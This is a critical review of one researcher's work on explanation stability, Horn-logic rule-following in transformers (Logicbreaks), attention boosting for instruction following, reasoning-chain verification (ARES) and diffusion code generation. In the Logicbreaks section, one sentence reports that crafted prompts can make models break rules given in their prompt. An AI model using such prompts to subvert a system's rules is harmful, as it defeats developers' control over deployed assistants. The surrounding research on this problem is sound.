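An explanation that selects the entire input is perfectly stable because there is nothing left to add, but it is useless. A smaller selection can also be stable but useless, such as a set of X-ray patches that matches nothing a radiologist would recognize. In his dissertation, Xue calls stability "one crucial but not all-encompassing aspect of reliability".

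Xue and colleagues cite a more basic criticism of feature attribution, a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that such methods perform poorly on sufficiently rich classes of models. A stability certificate does not resolve this problem, because it shows how adding features affects the prediction but does not establish whether the scores measured importance correctly.

*The FIX Benchmark* (2024), which Xue co-wrote, tests whether explanations use features that are meaningful to experts. The researchers worked with specialists in cosmology, psychology and medicine to assemble datasets, along with metrics that score how well automatically extracted features match the ones experts use. They chose features that each field generally accepts, so the benchmark does not settle what to do when experts disagree. Its metrics also may not suit other fields, and a high score doesn't show that a model relied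 on those features to make its prediction. Agreement with experts is separate from stability, so an explanation can have one without the other.

When an anomaly detector flags an unusual input, *AR-Pro* (2024) explains the anomaly by generating a repaired version of the input for comparison. For some tasks, this may be more helpful than a list of important features. Formal properties guide the repair, and one of them requires the repaired version to have a lower anomaly score than the original.

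Language models can explain their answers in sentences, without scoring each feature. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) extends the study of expert interpretability to these text explanations. Xue is again a co-author, along with researchers from departments of surgery, cardiovascular medicine and astronomy.

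## Language models: rules, reasoning and code, 2024 to 2026

A developer might tell a customer service chatbot to answer questions about orders and refuse everything else. Such chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict and generate text. Proving that the chatbot obeys these instructions requires a precise definition of what that means. *Logicbreaks* (Xue, Khare and colleagues, 2024) proposed one for rules in a model's prompt, and this became the specification part of Xue's dissertation. Xue developed the theory and ran the experiments on small models, and Avishree Khare ran those on LLMs.

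### A definition of following rules

The definition uses propositional Horn logic, a simple logic whose rules have the form "if P and Q, then R". One example comes from the video game Minecraft, where players make items out of other items. A sheep gives wool (A → B), wool gives string (B → C), and a log gives a stick (D → E). String and a stick together make a fishing rod (C ∧ E → F, where ∧ means "and"). The player starts with a sheep and a log, A and D. Correct inference applies every rule whose conditions already hold, adds the conclusions, and repeats:

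{A, D} → {A, B, D, E} → {A, B, C, D, E} → {A, B, C, D, E, F}

In the first step, A gives B and D gives E. In the second, B gives C. F requires both C and E, so it can be derived only in the third step. Nothing new follows after that.

A model that produces such a sequence should have three properties. It is monotone if each step keeps every known fact. Going from {A, D} to {B, D, E} is not monotone because it drops A. The model is maximal if each step applies every applicable rule. Going from {A, D} to {A, B, D} is not maximal because D should have given E. The model is sound if each step adds only what the rules allow. Going from {A, D} to {A, B, D, E, F} is unsound because the player has no string yet and can't make a fishing rod.

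Xue and colleagues proved that a sequence has all three properties exactly when it matches correct inference. Soundness ensures that each step contains only the right facts, and the other two properties ensure that it contains all of them. Any wrong step must therefore violate at least one of the three.

Under this definition, a model that derives one item at a time, as LLMs usually do when they write out their reasoning, is not maximal even if its final list is correct. In the LLM experiments, the researchers checked a simpler condition, whether the output left out a required item.

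### A transformer that follows the rules

A transformer layer, the building block of an LLM, has two parts. Attention lets each position in the input draw on the others, with weights that sum to 1, and a feedforward network then processes each position separately. Xue and colleagues proved that one layer with a single attention head (one set of such weights) can carry out every step of inference correctly. If there are n possible facts, the layer needs an embedding size of only 2n, with n numbers marking a rule's conditions and n marking its conclusions. The Minecraft example has six possible facts, so it needs an embedding size of 12.

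The construction gives each rule a score of −λ times its number of missing conditions, where λ is a large constant. At the start of the example, A → B and D → E score 0, B → C scores −λ, and C ∧ E → F scores −2λ. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the score, so the entries whose conditions hold share nearly all the attention equally. The layer adds up their conclusions, and the feedforward network rounds each total to 0 or 1.

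The weights on the other rules never reach exactly zero, and when many rules apply at once, each gets a smaller share. Longer inputs make both problems worse and require larger constants. The construction is therefore correct only up to a maximum input length, which has to be fixed in advance. (On his website, Xue also lists *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of such techniques for building algorithms into a transformer's weights.)

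The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. To test this, Xue trained one-layer, one-head versions of the language model GPT-2 on random problems with 32 rules each. Six rules formed a chain that took three steps to complete, and the other 26 could never apply. An answer counted as correct only if every fact was right at every step. Models with an embedding size of at least 2n were consistently accurate through all three steps, but accuracy began to drop in models with smaller embeddings.

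Xue concludes that the 2n bound is tight, but the evidence does not prove this, because suitable weights could exist even when a small model fails to learn them. The six useful rules also had the same structure in every problem, so the models might do worse on chains with a different structure.

The researchers then looked for something similar in an ordinary language model. They trained GPT-2 on crafting problems in English, where it reached at least 85% accuracy, and fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict which of up to 256 items the player could make. The probes were accurate, though their accuracy was higher in later layers and fell with more items. This is some evidence that the model's state can be described as a list of true and false facts. But the probes read the activations after GPT-2 had finished its reasoning, when the items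 it had derived were already in the text, and a probe can detect information that a model never uses.

The paper also shows that specially crafted prompts can make models break each of the three properties, and that models give less attention to the rules they then fail to apply.

Xue and colleagues caution that the link between their theory and LLMs is only correlational, so it does not support firm conclusions about large models. Their logic cannot directly express "for all" or "there exists", and it covers only rules in the prompt, not those a model learned in safety training. It also requires rules that break down into definite facts, as crafting recipes do. Instructions such as "be tactful" do not break down this way, and they account for much of the difficulty of specifying an LLM's behavior.

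### Steering attention toward instructions

Khare and Wong later used the framework, without Xue, to make models follow instructions more reliably. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) treats a prompt as a competition between the instruction's rules and rules implied by the rest of the text. Its method, InstaBoost, adds a constant B to the attention score of every token (word or piece of a word) in the instruction. This multiplies the token's weight by e^B before the model rescales the weights to sum to 1.

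Suppose that m instruction rules and k competing rules apply at some step. In the theory, the influence needed to override the instruction grows by a factor of roughly

(m·e^B + k) / (m + k).

With one instruction rule, three competing rules and B = 2.5, the factor is about 3.8. But if B is too large, the model neglects details in the user's message that are necessary for a relevant answer.

Guardieiro and colleagues found little sign of this drawback in a small *Logicbreaks*-type model, whose accuracy on ordinary problems fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% at B = 2.5. They also tested InstaBoost on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 15 tasks, including answering questions truthfully and avoiding toxic language. It matched or outperformed both plain prompting and other methods that intervene inside the model. Because InstaBoost changes attention directly, these results are better evidence than a correlation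 would be that attention affects whether an LLM follows instructions. They do not show that LLMs carry out Horn inference. Using InstaBoost also requires access to a model's internals.

### Checking a chain of reasoning

When an LLM writes out its reasoning, an early mistake can carry through to everything that follows. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the equation x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. A model miscopies the fraction as 3/5, derives 5x = 9x − 20 (a second mistake, since the 20 should be 21), and concludes that x = 5. The last step is valid algebra, but the correct answer is 14.

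A common way to check such a chain is to show all of it to another LLM, which acts as a judge. The judge may accept x = 5 because it follows from the previous line. Checking each step against only the original problem avoids this mistake, but the checker then has to redo the whole derivation in a single step, which is difficult when the chain is long.

The paper's method, ARES, checks each step using only the given information and earlier steps that passed. Because passing is often a matter of degree, ARES uses an entailment model, typically a prompted LLM, to estimate the probability that a set of premises supports the next step. It then adds the step to the premises with that probability. ARES goes through the chain many times with new random choices and scores each step by its average probability across runs.

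For example, suppose the entailment model gives a wrong step a probability of 0.1, and gives the next step a probability of 1 if the wrong step is among the premises and 0 otherwise. A checker that uses every earlier step as a premise gives the next step a score of 1. ARES keeps the wrong step in only about a tenth of its runs, so it gives the next step a score of about 0.1.

Computing an exact score would require checking every combination of kept and dropped premises, and 20 premises have more than a million combinations. ARES therefore estimates scores by random sampling, as Xue's work on soft stability did. The formula for the number of runs is the same, except that ln(2m/δ) replaces ln(2/δ) so that the guarantee covers all m steps of a chain at once. For 10 steps, 265 runs are enough to put every estimated score within 0.1 of its exact score with at least 90% confidence.

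The exact score is the average that the entailment model would give over unlimited runs, not the probability that the step is correct. If the entailment model confidently accepts a false step, ARES will give that step a high score, and the theorem will still hold. The guarantee also assumes that the given information is true. The theorem therefore controls only sampling error, which is much less than the paper's title suggests. As You and colleagues acknowledge, a poorly calibrated entailment model can make the scores unreliable, and ARES cannot find errors inside a single claim.

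They compared ARES with seven other methods on four benchmarks. The table gives macro-F1 scores, which balance missed errors against false alarms and give sound and unsound steps equal weight.

| Benchmark | ARES (GPT-4o-mini) | Best other method (GPT-4o-mini) | ARES (Qwen3-4B) | Best other method (Qwen3-4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | 64.0 | 64.3 | 63.6 | 67.5 |
| DeltaBench | 70.8 | 69.9 | 49.8 | 57.9 |
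| ClaimTrees | 90.3 | 62.8 | 72.3 | 52.1 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 63.3 | 58.9 | 51.7 | 60.1 |

Xue and colleagues report that ARES leads by an average of 8.2 points, which matches the GPT-4o-mini results. Nearly all of that lead comes from ClaimTrees. On PRMBench and DeltaBench, which contain natural reasoning chains, ARES and the best alternative are within a point of each other. The paper describes ARES as the best on both, although the LLM judge scored slightly higher on PRMBench. With Qwen3-4B, which often accepted whatever step came next, ARES led only on ClaimTrees.

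The researchers built ClaimTrees themselves to contain errors that spread. Each problem is a chain of if-then rules between meaningless symbols, much like the Horn logic of *Logicbreaks*, but one necessary rule has been removed. In one example, a step uses a rule that does not exist, and the next step applies a real rule to the result. The LLM judge scored the second step 1.00, while ARES scored it 0.00. On chains of up to 50 steps, ARES's F1 score stayed at or above 89%, while the other methods' scores fell to between 30% and 40%.

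ARES therefore works well on the problem it was designed for if the entailment model is good enough, but its practical value is less clear. Weiqiu You and colleagues found that errors propagated less in the natural datasets. They also found that the annotations did not always mark propagated errors, so these benchmarks may understate the method's value.

ARES takes more computation than a single check, but less than the formula implies. Many runs send the entailment model the same query, and reusing the answers cut queries to between 3% and 31% of the theoretical figure. Reducing the runs from 265 to 17 per step barely changed the results on 10-step ClaimTrees problems, but lowered the PRMBench score from 64.0 to 59.5. At 17 runs the guarantee allows an error of 0.4, which is too loose to be very useful, so the method's practical performance does not depend on a tight guarantee.

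### Code generation at Texas

As of January 2026, Xue was a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning in Texas. His website listed three recent interests: diffusion models for writing code, theorem proving in research mathematics, and the verification of LLM reasoning together with test-time scaling (using more computation to get better answers). None of the papers on the site was about theorem proving.

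In February 2026, Xue turned to the first of these interests in *AnCoder*, which appears to be his latest paper. Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026) tried to improve diffusion language models, which write text by filling in masked tokens over many steps instead of from left to right. This method could suit programs, whose parts depend on one another in both directions. But diffusion models often write code that does not run, partly because the most informative tokens may stay masked until late in the process.

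AnCoder has two networks. The first concentrates on predicting important tokens, called anchors, and the second uses its output to predict the rest. The anchors are keywords such as `if` and `while`, along with the names of variables and functions. Earlier work by Rout and others treated all anchors alike, but AnCoder weights them in training by their depth in the program's syntax tree, a diagram of how its parts nest. Anchors near the top get full weight, and beyond a certain depth each further level roughly halves it. This encourages the model to fill in a program's outline before its details, but AnCoder doesn't enforce that order during generation, so it offers no guarantee about the finished program.

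To test whether the tree was useful, Xue and colleagues masked a token and revealed others as hints. The token's ancestors, which are the tokens above it on the same branch, helped more than random ones. For `mid` in the line `return mid`, the nearest ancestor is `return` and the furthest is the `def` that opens the function. Revealing the nearest ancestors first helped fastest. AnCoder instead tends to start from the top of the tree, which still reveals a token's ancestors before the token itself.

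They built AnCoder from Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a small model that writes from left to right. They compared AnCoder with a diffusion baseline of the same size and design on HumanEval, which has 164 Python problems, and MBPP, which has 974. A program solves a problem if it passes all the supplied tests.

| Model | Parameters | HumanEval: valid syntax | HumanEval: solved | MBPP: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
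| Left-to-right model | 494 million | 93.90% | 26.83% | 36.55% |
| Diffusion baseline | 809 million | 65.58% | 3.29% | 6.34% |
| AnCoder, anchoring off | 809 million | 72.24% | 4.80% | 8.64% |
| AnCoder | 809 million | 74.72% | 5.45% | 9.10% |

AnCoder beat the baseline by 2.16 points on HumanEval, but it gained 1.51 of those points even with anchoring switched off. Unlike the baseline, that version can re-mask and retry some of its tokens, which probably explains most of the gain. The other 0.65 points amount to about one problem out of 164. Xue and colleagues also chose the strength of the anchoring by testing on HumanEval, which may have inflated the result. The tables show results after 2,048 filling-in steps, but after 1,024, AnCoder solved slightly fewer HumanEval problems with anchoring than without it (4.27% against 4.48%).

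The evidence on syntax is more consistent. Anchoring increased the share of programs with valid syntax by 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points across both benchmarks and all four step counts tested.

AnCoder solves only about a fifth as many HumanEval problems as the smaller model it came from, so the results do not support Xue and colleagues' description of anchored diffusion as a "parameter-efficient path to high-quality code generation". They acknowledge that every diffusion model they tested performed worse than that smaller model. Constrained decoding, which restricts a model's choices during generation to those the programming language allows, is a more direct way to produce valid syntax. Xue and colleagues regard it as complementary to anchoring.
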